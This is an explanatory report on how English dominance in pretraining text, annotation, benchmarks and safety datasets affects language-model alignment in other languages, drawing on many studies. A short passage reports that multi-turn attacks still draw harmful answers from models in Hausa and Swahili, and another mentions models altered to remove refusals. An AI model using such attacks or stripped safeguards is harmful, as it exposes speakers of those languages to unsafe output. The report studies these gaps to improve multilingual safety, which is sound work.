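# English-centric assumptions in language technology and their effect on AI alignment in other languages

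## How language models are trained and aligned, and where one language can be favoured

Language technology is software that works with human language, such as translation, search and the chatbots that now run on large language models. People speak around 7,000 languages, yet researchers have built and tested most of this software in English. Ruder (2020), in *Why You Should Do NLP Beyond English*, pointed out that most of the field's progress had come in English and a few other high-resource languages, which have a lot of digital text and hand-labelled data. Low-resource languages have little of either.

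Systems trained on English data often do well in other languages too. This matters for alignment, the further training that makes a language model helpful and gets it to refuse harmful requests, because alignment relies on human judgements, which are expensive to collect. If judgements collected in English also work for other languages, a company can align a model for Turkish speakers without consulting any of them. That may be a cheap way to serve more people, or it may impose other people's preferences on them. We need to understand why English data works for other languages to tell which is happening.

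To illustrate the stages of training, suppose a tenant in Izmir types *Ev sahibim kirayı ne kadar artırabilir?* ("How much can my landlord raise the rent?"). The right answer depends on Turkish law, and the verb, *artırabilir*, combines "rise", "cause to", "can" and a tense ending in a single word where English uses several. Both facts cause problems for a system built around English.

### Pretraining

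In pretraining, a tokeniser cuts a huge body of text into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments of words. The model learns to predict each token from the ones before it, without human labels. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model supplied George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida and stray facts about calendar years. A base model might respond to the tenant's question with another question or an advertisement for a flat.

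How well the model handles Turkish depends partly on how much Turkish was in its training text. OBDILCI's *www state of multilingualism*, a set of estimates from April 2026, puts Turkish at 1.14% of the whole web and 1.76% of the million most visited sites. But developers do not train on the web as it is. Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, estimated the language mix behind several open models by having each one generate 100,000 passages with no prompt and counting the languages in the output. English made up 43% of their sample of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, but an estimated 92% of the training text for Llama 3.1, 75% for Google's Gemma 3, and 73% for Qwen 3, from the Chinese company Alibaba. They checked the method against Llama 2, whose developers published its language mix, and found rank correlations of 0.77 and 0.80.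 These measure agreement on the order of the languages, not the exact percentages, so the estimates are rough. Still, the published English share for Llama 2 was about 90%.

Sampling rules can also change each language's share of the training data in ways that have little to do with how much text it has. The training data in *TokEval* (2026), a suite for comparing tokenisers, was 36.9% English web text and 0.6% Turkish, measured in bytes. The researchers drew whole documents at random, with weights based on how much text each language had in the source collection. Average document length differs between languages, so Russian rose from 33% of the multilingual portion to 54%, while Chinese fell from 12% to 4%. Training can also favour one variety of a language over another. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) looks for a bias towards American over British English, starting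 with six widely used pretraining collections.

### Supervised fine-tuning

Developers next show the base model questions paired with good answers and train it to reproduce the answers, token by token. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the classic version of this method, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations and rank outputs. This stage used about 13,000 prompts, and the dataset as a whole was over 96% English. After this training, a model replies to the tenant instead of just continuing the text.

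A developer can get Turkish demonstrations by paying Turkish speakers to write them. Translating the English ones is cheaper, but it introduces translationese, the traits that distinguish translated text from text first written in a language, such as phrasing carried over from the original. A translated answer can be grammatical Turkish and still read like English. Its content can also be unsuited to Turkish readers. For example, an American answer about rent may depend on the state or city, so even a careful translation would not be useful in Izmir.

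English phrasing can enter a model's other languages even without translated demonstrations. *I play of the cello* (2026) reports tests of whether multilingual models favour a language's own constructions over ones carried across from another language. Models trained mainly on English generally favoured the native construction more strongly in English than in other languages. These models also tended to show strong preferences on the same sentence pairs. Their preferences correlated at about 0.76 to 0.84 with one another, but at only 0.36 to 0.64 with those of models centred on other languages. The training mix is a likelier explanation than differences in sentence difficulty, which should have produced much the same pattern in all the models.

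### Reward modelling

It is easier to recognise a good answer than to write one. Developers therefore collect preference data: an annotator, a person paid or recruited to label data, reads two answers to the same question and marks the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to turn such choices into scores. Write *r(x, y)* for the score it gives to answer *y* to question *x*. The standard method rests on the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, in which the probability that a judge prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns that difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Training then minimises, on average over all the pairs,

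loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

Suppose the annotator prefers an answer that explains the Turkish rule to one that tells the tenant to ask the landlord, and the reward model scores the first answer 1.2 and the second 0.2. The difference is 1, σ(1) is about 0.73, and the loss is about 0.31. If the scores were swapped, σ(−1) would be about 0.27 and the loss about 1.31, so training would change the scores much more. Equal scores give a loss of about 0.69.

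Because the training loss depends only on the difference between two answers' scores, a reward model could score every Turkish answer two points below its English equivalent without affecting the loss on Turkish pairs. This does no harm while Turkish answers are compared only with each other. But if an English answer to the Turkish question is included, it scores two points higher than an equivalent answer in Turkish.

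The scores can be no more reliable than the choices they are based on. A common check is annotator agreement, or how often two annotators give the same item the same label. With two answers to choose from, random guessing gives 50% agreement. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labellers agreed 72 to 73% of the time, and the InstructGPT contractors agreed 72.6% of the time. Both projects were run largely or wholly in English, and two trained people still disagreed on more than a quarter of comparisons.

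The hiring of annotators can favour English. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) lists "excellent proficiency in English" among the qualifications expected of labellers, and describes how the InstructGPT team screened candidates by how closely their labels matched the researchers' own. Some later projects have recruited more widely. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) released 40,476 comparisons, of which 8,063 cover 13 languages other than English, and required annotators to be fluent in the languages they judged. Turkish is not among the 13. The instructions asked annotators to justify each choice in 10 to 50 English words, even when the text they were judging was in Korean.

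Agreement was lower in that multilingual subset. Wang and colleagues reported a weighted kappa of 0.857 there, against 0.894 to 0.897 for the other subsets. This statistic allows for chance agreement and counts large disagreements more heavily. A different company supplied the multilingual annotators, and the prompts may have been easier, which would make the two answers closer in quality. Either difference could explain the lower agreement, even if people annotate just as reliably outside English. All the figures are also inflated, because the researchers had already removed outlying annotations and the most disputed samples.

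Other projects derive their preferences from English. *CAPO* (2025) builds preference pairs in Turkish and seven other languages from machine translations of English sentences, with a human editor's corrected version as the chosen answer and the raw machine output as the rejected one. A human has judged the Turkish wording, but the sentences' content comes from English. *CM-Align* (2025) criticises a different shortcut, which uses a model's English answer as the standard for picking its best and worst answers in other languages. Some English answers are poor, and relying on them misleads the training in those other languages.

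Annotation instructions can favour English even when native speakers do the labelling. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) studies how models respond to factual errors, and two native speakers labelled the responses in each language. Annotators working in languages other than English first studied labels and reasons that a lead annotator had produced from English translations. Agreement within each language was high, with a kappa of at least 0.80, but two annotators who learned from the same English-based examples can agree closely and both be wrong about a language such as Turkish. In a few cases, native speakers disputed the English-based labels, or the categories did not fit the language neatly.

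### Reward optimisation

Developers can use a trained reward model in two main ways. One is best-of-n, which leaves the language model unchanged. The language model generates *n* answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. If four answers to the tenant score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the tenant sees the first.

Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. The model generates an answer, the reward model scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model close to its fine-tuned starting point, because without it the model ends up producing answers that score highly only because of the reward model's mistakes. In symbols, training maximises the average of r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ), where π is the probability that the model now gives to the answer, π₀ is the probability it gave before this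 stage, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

Either way, a bias in the reward model affects the answers the tenant gets. If the annotators were mostly Americans who liked a breezy tone, the tenant may get a breezy answer about the law.

Developers have added to the training process since 2022. Lambert describes training with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check replaces the reward model for questions with a right answer, as in mathematics. Lambert also describes AI feedback, in which a language model supplies the preferences. Human preferences remain useful where no automatic check exists. Collecting them well can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or even millions, which is probably part of the reason so few teams repeat it in a second language.

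### Cross-lingual transfer

The expense is a major reason to use cross-lingual transfer, in which training on data in one language improves performance in another. The source language is the language of the labelled data on which developers train a system. The target language is the one in which people use or test it. Transfer is "zero-shot" when developers use no labelled data in the target language, though the term often describes only one stage of training. In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) call their method zero-shot because they train the reward model without target-language preference data, but most of their experiments use target-language examples for fine-tuning.

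A reward model that can tell good answers from bad in English should also be able to do so in Turkish, because pretraining exposes it to both languages and a good English answer is usually still good once translated. The assumption about translation is the weak one, and Wu and colleagues accept that it can fail where culture matters. In the rent question, for example, a reward model trained on English preferences may well pick out the clear and polite answer, but those preferences are unlikely to have included anything about Turkish tenancy law.

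### Why English might do well

English often works well as a source language, but nobody has settled why. Wu and colleagues suggested that English may have more and better annotators, or that modelling assumptions may suit English, but they tested neither explanation. There are other possible explanations, and several may be true at once.

| Possible cause | How it would favour English | What would help other languages |
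|---|---|---|
| The language itself | Patterns learned from English happen to carry over well | Keep English as a source, and check what fails to carry over |
| Amount of data | Models see far more English text and more English labels | Collect more text and labels in other languages |
| Quality of data | English annotators have better training or clearer instructions | Recruit and train native speakers, and write guidelines in their language |
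| Design of the models | Developers tuned the tokeniser and other parts on English | Redesign those parts and tune them on several languages |
| Measurement of success | Tests and judges reward what works in English | Write tests in each language and have its speakers judge the answers |

The modelling assumption in the fourth row, also called an inductive bias, is a design choice that makes a system favour some patterns before it is trained on any data. Ruder gives the example of n-gram models, an older technique that predicts a word from the few words before it. These models do much worse on languages with elaborate word forms and fairly free word order, even though nothing in the method is specific to English. In Turkish, for instance, if every form of the verb *artırmak*, "to raise", counts as a separate word, each form appears rarely in the training data and the model learns little about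 any of them.

Measurement is the easiest of the five to overlook. Takase and Honda note that researchers commonly write reasoning tests in English and then translate them, and that MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, includes questions on US history and US law. Their own results suggest that the choice of test matters. Across a range of models, scores on mathematics and knowledge questions translated into Japanese rose with the total amount of training computation, regardless of the language of the training text, while scores on questions about Japanese culture rose with the computation spent on Japanese text. This evidence is only suggestive, because the models differed in many other ways and the fitted lines explain only about 60% of the variation. Still, a developer who used only the translated questions could conclude that English-heavy training serves Japanese speakers well,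 when the questions about Japanese culture could lead to the opposite conclusion.

Which remedy is worth paying for to improve a model for Turkish speakers depends on the cause of the problem. If the annotation guidelines are poor, doubling the number of Turkish labels will mostly produce more of the same errors. If the tokeniser splits Turkish verbs badly, better annotators will not fix it. If the tests are at fault, the developer may never learn of the problem, because the model can pass a translated test and still confidently give a tenant in Izmir advice based on another country's rent law.

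## Counts of datasets: what exists in English and in other languages

The simplest explanation for why language technology works better in English is that there is more English data. Researchers have counted labelled datasets, pretraining text, benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) and safety data by language. English leads in every category, but the size of its lead depends a lot on what they counted.

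### Labelled datasets

Yu, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Counting Datasets*, recorded how each dataset was made as well as how many there were. In December 2021 they searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of papers on computational linguistics, and Hugging Face, a site where researchers share data. They kept labelled datasets for tasks that require a system to produce an output from a text, such as the answer to a question, and left out plain text and machine translation data. This gave them 156 datasets covering 222 languages. Three of the researchers then classified each dataset on 13 attributes, including its task, its size, and the sources of its text and labels.

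The average language had 5.6 datasets, which doesn't sound too bad. But many of those datasets have labels that no person wrote. A program can, for example, take the bullet points on a news story as a summary of it, even if they mention facts that the story leaves out. A system trained on such pairs may learn to add facts of its own. Programs like this work on any language edition of a website, so they reach far more languages than human annotators do:

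| Source of the labels | Datasets | Languages covered |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 63 | 56 |
| The dataset's authors, or linguists | 37 | 43 |
| A program | 53 | 210 |
| Existing linguistic resources | 5 | 24 |
| Not documented | 9 | 18 |

Some datasets used several methods, so they appear in more than one row. Of the languages, 68% had no manually annotated data. On average, 43.4% of datasets in the ten best-served languages had only automatic labels, compared with 84.9% across all languages. Yu and colleagues calculated the share for each language before averaging, so a language with a single scraped dataset affects the 84.9% average as much as Spanish does.

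Counting examples instead of datasets would not solve the problem. Of the 81 datasets with more than 10,000 examples per language, 35 had automatic labels, and low-resource languages did not necessarily have smaller datasets. The sources of text were also limited. People had written text specifically for the task in only 40 of the 222 languages, while Wikipedia supplied text in 184. A system whose only labelled training text in a language comes from Wikipedia may handle encyclopedia articles well but struggle with a tenant's hurried question about rent.

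About a fifth of the datasets involved translation. The share was 62% among datasets designed to study cross-lingual transfer, compared with about 9% among those designed for one task in one language. Researchers who study transfer are therefore especially likely to use translated tests, which can make a system trained on English look better than it is.

The survey left out English-only datasets, so it can't be used to measure English's overall lead. It also missed some languages that have data, including ten indigenous languages of the Americas that a separate study had recently covered.

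### Pretraining text and benchmarks

English is still far ahead in more recent counts of pretraining text. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (2026) puts English at nearly half of all web addresses. This measure is rough because one address may hold a sentence and another a whole book, but it is close to Takase and Honda's figure for Common Crawl. They estimated a much higher English share in the text that developers used, so developers' choices probably account for much of the imbalance in models' training text.

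The largest count of benchmarks is by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks*. They used a language model to screen the abstracts of 370,000 papers from 2021 to 2024, checked the results by hand, and found 2,024 papers containing non-English benchmarks. Although they excluded English-only benchmarks, English was still the most common language, with nearly 1,000 appearances. News supplied 17% of the benchmarks and law only 3.8%, so few of them would check a model's advice on a subject like Turkish tenancy law.

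Coverage is narrower still in some specialised fields. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025) counted 56 medical benchmarks, of which 45 used English and 17 used Chinese. Arabic, Russian, Portuguese, Japanese and Hindi typically appeared in two to six each. Gaps also remain among the languages of rich countries. Of the seven general benchmarks in *Multilingual European Language Models* (2025), only one covered as many as 23 of the European Union's 24 official languages.

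Two of the surveys seem to disagree about how much benchmark material is translated. Wu, Wang and colleagues found that 61.4% of benchmarks were not translations. Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, examined 51 benchmarks containing 242 datasets in 219 languages. They found that 56% of the material was translated from English, 36% was original to the language, and 8% was partly adapted.

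Much of the disagreement may come from what each survey counted. Uppadhyay and colleagues counted each language in each dataset separately. Suppose nine teams each write a test in their own language, and a tenth translates an English test into 30 languages. Nine of the ten tests (90%) are untranslated, but 30 of the 39 dataset-language pairs (77%) are translations. The second figure is closer to what a speaker of one of those 30 languages needs to know. The two surveys also sampled different benchmarks, which may also explain part of the difference.

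Some evidence suggests that benchmarks written in a language measure models better than translated ones. Wu, Wang and colleagues compared models' benchmark scores with human judgements of the models. Scores on CMMLU, a general knowledge test written in Chinese, had a correlation of 0.68 with the human judgements, where 1 is perfect agreement. Scores on two translated equivalents had correlations of 0.47 and 0.49. The comparison covers only one language, and the tests differ in content as well as origin, but it suggests that a language with ten translated benchmarks may be worse off than one with a few good local ones.

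A language can also appear in benchmarks but be tested on only a few kinds of task. Uppadhyay and colleagues sorted tests into 15 kinds of task. The ten best-resourced languages had tests for a median of 14 kinds, while the 160 low-resource languages typically had tests for one to three. In the group with the least data, translation and simple classification made up more than half of the entries, and safety made up 1%. Across all 219 languages, the researchers found only about 25 dataset-language pairs that tested safety.

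Some of their other figures may be unreliable. They report that 36 or 37% of languages appear in only one dataset, but give the count as 48 of 219, which is 22%.

### Who makes the data

Uppadhyay and colleagues found that Europe and East Asia depend most on translated tests, while sub-Saharan Africa has the highest share of original material. They credit African projects in which local researchers built datasets from scratch, such as MasakhaNER, which tests whether a system can pick out the names of people and places. Africa still has far fewer tests than Europe.

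Yu and colleagues found signs that a language gets more datasets when more researchers speak it. They estimated the number of researchers who speak each language from the number of papers each country submitted to ACL 2020, a leading conference in the field. Their estimates correlated at 0.57 with a language's total number of datasets and at 0.71 with its number of manually annotated ones. The stronger correlation for manual annotation makes sense, because a team can scrape Telugu websites without reading Telugu, but someone who knows the language has to write the annotation guidelines and check the work.

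The estimate is crude because it counts a Turkish researcher at an American university towards English. The researchers left English and Chinese out of their plot because both were so dominant. They also looked at the supply of annotators on Prolific, a site for recruiting people for paid studies. In January 2022 it had 93,056 active workers whose first language was English and 288 whose first language was Turkish. The number of workers had a correlation of 0.58 with the number of datasets.

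The amount of web text in a language predicted its number of datasets better than either of the other two measures, with a correlation of 0.79. More researchers may well lead to more datasets, but these correlations can't establish that, because languages with many researchers also tend to have many annotators, a lot of text and richer speakers. It is therefore hard to tell which of these a language most needs.

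### Safety and alignment data

Of the 144 open safety datasets reviewed in *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024), 113 are only in English. This is the most quoted figure on safety data, repeated in later papers including *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026). The review covers datasets published between June 2018 and December 2024 and defines safety broadly, including social bias, toxic language, harmful advice and attempts to trick a model into misbehaving.

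Another 16 of the datasets combine English with other languages, so English appears in 129 of the 144. Ten are only in Chinese. Arabic, Swedish, Hindi, Korean and French have one single-language dataset each, and Turkish has none. One dataset covers 106 languages through automatic translation from English. The other 143 together cover only 31 languages. Röttger and colleagues found the datasets by publishing a list, asking for additions on Twitter and Reddit, and following up references. That method probably favours work that English speakers know about, so the true imbalance may be somewhat smaller.

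The review classed 112 of the 144 datasets as intended only for testing models, and six as examples of good conversations made specifically for training. The count is therefore better evidence about whether anyone would notice an unsafe answer in Turkish than about how companies train their models to avoid one. Companies may also have private training data in other languages, which no public survey would find.

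Research papers have a similar imbalance. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 safety publications from the main computational linguistics conferences and workshops. Papers that studied only English outnumbered the rest by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. The field also grew, so the wider gap does not by itself mean that other languages' share fell. Still, Chinese, which has plenty of data and speakers, appeared only about a tenth as often as English. Half of the English-only papers never named the language they studied, so readers can easily mistake a result about English for one about language models in general.

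All these surveys count a language as covered if a dataset includes it. In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) examined this coverage in 20 datasets that include Hausa, Swahili or French. They assessed each language's portion of a dataset separately, for a total of 25 portions. For each portion, they compared the claims in the dataset's paper with that paper's methods section and with the files available for download.

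Some of the data was missing. One Hausa dataset was reported to contain 17,150 labelled tweets, but they were never released. Another was reported to contain 986 Hausa items, but only 300 were available. Other data appeared several times under different names. Swahili had ten portions, more than French, but four of them used the same pool of tweets, which successive teams had relabelled. Testing a model on two of those four therefore does not provide two independent tests.

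The quality of a single dataset can also differ between languages. UbuntuGuard, a safety benchmark for African languages, was built from questions that experts had written in English. Language models used the questions to generate safety policies and conversations, which were then translated by machine. The pass mark was 70 on an automatic measure of translation quality. The Swahili policies scored 93.3, while the Hausa policies scored 66.4 but were released anyway. The Hausa conversations scored 93.3, so neither the translation system nor the quality measure can have had a general problem with Hausa. The formal language of policy documents may have been harder to translate. In each language, one native speaker had checked 20 samples.

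Onuoha and colleagues also looked for material that people had originally written in each language on six types of harm. They found it for four types in French, four in Swahili and two in Hausa. Neither Swahili nor Hausa had any on self-harm or sexual content, and Hausa had no self-harm data at all, even in translation. People often raise these subjects indirectly, so a translated English prompt may not reflect how a Hausa speaker would raise them.

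The amount of data in a language did not predict all of the gaps. Swahili had original data on misinformation from a project on an election, while French had only translations. Annotator agreement did not track the amount of data either. Only six of the 25 portions had an agreement figure specific to their language. Kappa was highest for Hausa, at 0.75, and lowest for Swahili, at 0.13, where 0 means agreement no better than chance. The Swahili annotators were local fact-checkers whom the project had recruited for their knowledge of Kenya. Onuoha and colleagues suspect that the categories caused the low agreement, because the project had designed them for comparing countries and they may not have matched distinctions that Kenyans make.

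This small audit covered three languages. One person graded each portion, and the researchers did not measure how often a second person would have agreed. The missing files and repeated tweets are documented, but the grades for the severity of each gap are less certain.

Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about Africa through a broader search. In *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, they narrowed about 1,500 papers to 50 and found fewer safety benchmarks for African languages than for those of other multilingual regions. They describe only three, including UbuntuGuard. They considered only studies written in English, so they may have missed work published locally.

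### Whether missing data makes models worse

A count of datasets can show that something is missing. If no public dataset has Hausa examples about self-harm, an outside researcher who wants to test a model on that topic in Hausa has to write new ones. It is much harder to tell from a count why a model behaves badly.

Lemofouet and colleagues attribute weaker safety in low-resource languages to several causes, including limited pretraining data and a lack of preference data from native speakers. The same languages tend to be short of both kinds of data, so a count of papers can't separate these causes. Their argument depends instead on the experiments they cite.

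Attackers can still get harmful answers in Hausa and Swahili by spreading a request over several turns of conversation, though simpler attacks now mostly fail. The audit found almost no conversational safety data for either language, and all of it came from UbuntuGuard's machine translations. Onuoha and colleagues suggest that models may fail against this kind of attack because developers had nothing better to train on. But they accept that the cause could run the other way, and that companies may have seen no reason to collect such data until somebody demonstrated the attack. They also cannot know what data the companies used.

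Counting manual labels does not measure their quality. Yu and colleagues put every crowdsourced dataset in the same category, though they found large differences in accuracy between languages in their own small experiment with crowdworkers.

To test whether missing data causes the failures, researchers have to change the data while keeping the model the same. Krasnodębska and colleagues did this with preference data in 12 European languages. They built more than 4,000 pairs per language, each with a refusal as the chosen answer and a harmful reply as the rejected one. Language models wrote the prompts and answers, so a survey would count 12 newly covered languages even though no native speaker had written any of the answers. The researchers trained copies of two Llama 3.1 models, which other developers had modified to remove their tendency to refuse, on different mixtures of languages. For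 the smaller model, training on English alone worked slightly better on average than training on all 12 languages, despite using a twelfth of the data. For the larger model, it worked much worse. The same datasets were available for both models, so counting them would have led to the same prediction for each.

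## Annotation experiments: whether labels in other languages are worse, and why

One proposed reason for English's success as a source language is that it has more and better annotators. English does have far more annotators on the best-known recruitment sites. It is less clear whether they are better, because poor labels in other languages often come from poor recruitment.

### The supply of annotators

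In January 2022, Yu and colleagues found 136,884 available workers on the recruitment site Prolific. About 70% had English as their first language, and the rest spoke 60 other languages. The number of workers in a language had little to do with how many people speak it. Polish had 5,609 workers, Hindi 245, Japanese 95, Swahili 89, and Burmese, Somali and Uzbek fewer than 25 each. Hundreds of millions of people speak Hindi, so many more could do the work than the site had recruited.

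The count is nearly five years old and covers only Prolific. It records only first languages, so a Pole who is fluent in German isn't counted as a German speaker. Some countries have their own platforms, such as SelectStar and DeepNatural in South Korea, so Prolific's 287 Korean speakers are probably a small part of the workforce a developer could hire. English's lead matters most to researchers who recruit only on English-language sites.

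### Labels from crowdworkers

Amazon Mechanical Turk, the crowdsourcing site that dataset builders used most, published no figures on its workers' languages. Yu and colleagues tested it with a job that asked workers to rate Amazon product reviews in six languages as very negative, somewhat negative, somewhat positive or very positive. They treated the reviewer's star rating as the correct answer and left out three-star reviews as too ambiguous. Each language had 20 reviews, and each review received ten labels. Workers needed to have had at least 95% of their past work accepted, and had to live in the United States or one of the five countries with the most speakers of the language.

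Workers in the languages other than English also had to translate an English sentence about Washington, D.C., without translation software. Widely used software made mistakes on this sentence, which helped the researchers spot copied answers. They then reposted the job in four languages with Mechanical Turk's fluency check switched on, at an extra $1 per assignment. The site offered no such check for Japanese, and the English workers did not take one.

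| Language | Labels without the check | Correct | Labels with the check | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 200 | 77.0% | – | – |
| Spanish | 200 | 51.5% | 140 | 95.0% |
| German | 200 | 48.5% | 40 | 95.0% |
| French | 200 | 57.0% | 60 | 100% |
| Japanese | 200 | 65.5% | – | – |
| Chinese | 200 | 53.5% | 30 | 80.0% |

These figures count a label as correct if it gets positive or negative right, so guessing would score 50%. Without the check, accuracy in the five other languages averaged 55.2%, and the German labels were slightly worse than guessing. On the full four-way scale, where guessing would score 25%, the Japanese labels were slightly more accurate than the English ones (44% versus 42%).

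Workers' use of machine translation helps to explain the poor results. Without the check, a third of workers pasted in the output of a translation program, compared with 7% when the check was used. The real share without the check may have been 40%. The results list 40 copied translations, and if every form had ten reviews, as the sample form does, there would have been 100 forms across the five languages.

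Much of the gap therefore came from the site's screening. German speakers can easily tell whether a German review is favourable, but the usual filters for location and past work let through people who can't read German.

The pilot can't show that screened German workers are as good as screened English ones, because nobody screened the English workers. The checked samples are also tiny. Each form had ten reviews, and the German figure of 95% comes from four forms and the Chinese figure of 80% from three. The check also made recruitment much slower. Every unchecked job finished within seven hours, but the checked ones expired after four days without collecting all their labels. Yu and colleagues suspect that many fluent workers had never obtained the qualification, partly because it was unclear how to get it.

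The researchers also tried a cheaper filter, keeping only forms where the worker had written a valid translation of their own. Accuracy rose from 63.5% to 81.0%, a little above the English figure. But the 63.5% matches the accuracy of all 1,270 non-English labels, from checked and unchecked workers combined, so some of the rise probably comes from keeping more of the checked workers than of the unchecked ones. The filter also requires good English, so a German who reads no English could label every review correctly and still fail the translation. Even some of the native speakers whom the researchers asked for reference translations misread "formally" as "formerly".

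Collecting extra labels is a poor substitute for screening workers. Suppose five workers label each review, the majority decides, and the workers make their mistakes independently. If each worker is right 77% of the time, the majority is right about 92% of the time. If each is right 55.2% of the time, the majority is right only about 60% of the time. A developer who used unscreened workers in Spanish could therefore pay for five labels per review and still get worse data than one label per review from English workers would give.

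English labels are not especially reliable either. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2024), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, collected estimates of error rates in some widely used English datasets. About 6% of labels were wrong in the test portion of a standard dataset for recognising names, 24% in a dataset for relations between people and organisations, and up to 30% in a dataset for emotions. They also reviewed how researchers had managed annotation and rated the effort as subpar in 30% of the studies. Few papers mentioned training annotators or running a pilot first.

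### Labels from trained annotators

Results are much more even across languages when a project recruits and trains its annotators carefully. For *MENLO*, a Meta project, Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) collected 6,423 preference pairs in 47 language varieties, including several kinds of English and Spanish. Nearly 2,000 annotators produced 81,014 annotations. Annotators had to come from a region where people speak the variety and pass a screening test. One or two expert annotators per language gave them feedback.

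At least three annotators scored both answers in each pair from 1 to 5, following written rubrics that describe what earns each score. The rubrics cover an answer's fluency, its tone, whether the tone suits the place, and whether the facts are right for the place. Each of these four aspects has several types of question with their own criteria. An annotator judging facts, for example, considers whether the answer is accurate, complete and relevant to the place, and whether it takes a local person's point of view.

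The tenant's question about rent in Izmir illustrates the scale. An answer that invented a rent law, or explained basic facts about Turkey to a Turkish tenant, would score 1. General advice about landlords with a few mistakes would score 2. An answer with no obvious errors but little depth would score 3, and an accurate and complete one would score 4. A 5 would also need details that even a well-informed local might find useful. Two annotators with different tastes can reach the same score because they are checking for the same things.

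Whitehouse and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Like kappa, this agreement statistic is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The average was 0.84, and the averages for individual varieties ranged from 0.79 to 0.85. British and Indian English scored 0.83, the same as Turkish, and Australian English scored 0.81. Gujarati and Kenyan Swahili had the highest agreement, at 0.85. In the safety data that Onuoha and colleagues audited, kappa for Swahili was only 0.13. The statistics and tasks differ, but a gap that large is hard to attribute to the Swahili language.

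Before the main project, the researchers piloted the labelling in five languages they spoke themselves, and struggled to agree on whether an answer's tone suited the place. In those languages, the share of ratings within one point of each other rose from 75% in the pilot to 84% in the main project. But the researchers also changed the prompts, guidelines and labelling software between the two, so nobody can tell how much the rubric contributed. The change varied by language, with agreement rising from 74% to 92% in German but falling from 79% to 71% in Italian.

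The reported alpha of 0.84 may also be somewhat high. Across the whole dataset, 80% of ratings were within one point of each other. Given how widely the scores varied, that level of agreement would normally produce an alpha nearer 0.7. The researchers may have used a different form of the statistic or calculated it on cleaner data. The comparison between languages should still hold if they treated every language the same way.

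A similar calculation changes how the lower multilingual agreement in HelpSteer3-Preference looks. The weighted kappa that Wang and colleagues used compares the observed gaps between annotators with the gaps expected by chance, and chance gaps are smaller when everyone stays near the middle of the scale. The multilingual annotators did stay nearer the middle, with a standard deviation of 1.70 points compared with 2.04 for the general English part. The average squared gap between two annotators is roughly

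2 × (1 − κ) × (standard deviation)²

This comes to 0.83 for the multilingual part (kappa 0.857) and 0.87 for the English part (kappa 0.896). These figures are approximate because the published standard deviations are for combined scores. But they suggest that the multilingual annotators disagreed about as much as the English ones, and that their kappa was lower mainly because they gave fewer extreme ratings.

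### The same people in two languages

Comparisons of labels in different languages usually also compare different annotators. *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, 2023) avoided this confound by having the same people label in both German and English. Earlier research had found that bilingual people feel swearwords less strongly in their second language and sometimes make different moral judgements in it. The researchers therefore expected people to label less consistently when the language changed.

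The researchers recruited 30 native German speakers who were fluent in English. Each participant labelled 96 short texts as hateful or not, half in English and half in German. At least two weeks later, they labelled the same 96 texts again, half in the same language as before and half in the other. The researchers analysed the labels from the 22 people who finished both rounds and passed every attention check.

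When people labelled the same items again a few weeks later, they gave the same label 74.5% of the time, with individuals ranging from 20% to 91.6%. Changing the language did not detectably reduce consistency. People were slightly more consistent when the language had changed (76.9%) than when it had not (72.3%), though eight of the 22 showed the opposite pattern. A difference of a few points between an English dataset and a German one could easily come from people's inconsistency over time.

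Abercrombie and colleagues found that annotators agreed with each other on 64.6% of the English texts and 63.4% of the German ones. The gap was wider when they compared the majority label with the original label, which other annotators had given to the English text. These matched for 74.0% of the English texts and 68.9% of the German ones. Dataset builders often translate a text and keep its English label, and this result suggests that some labels no longer fit after translation. However, the study used fewer than a hundred texts, so the gap amounts to only a few of them.

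The study is small and covers two closely related languages, and all its participants knew both well. It gave them only a short definition of hateful speech, without detailed rules, to bring out their own views. More training would probably have made them more consistent, which might have made the effect of language easier to see.

### Who labels preference data

The people who label preference data are rarely a representative sample of a language's speakers. Every annotator for *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), an early DeepMind alignment study, lived in the United Kingdom and spoke English as a first language. Later projects have included annotators from more countries and languages, but how they recruit still affects whose preferences they collect.

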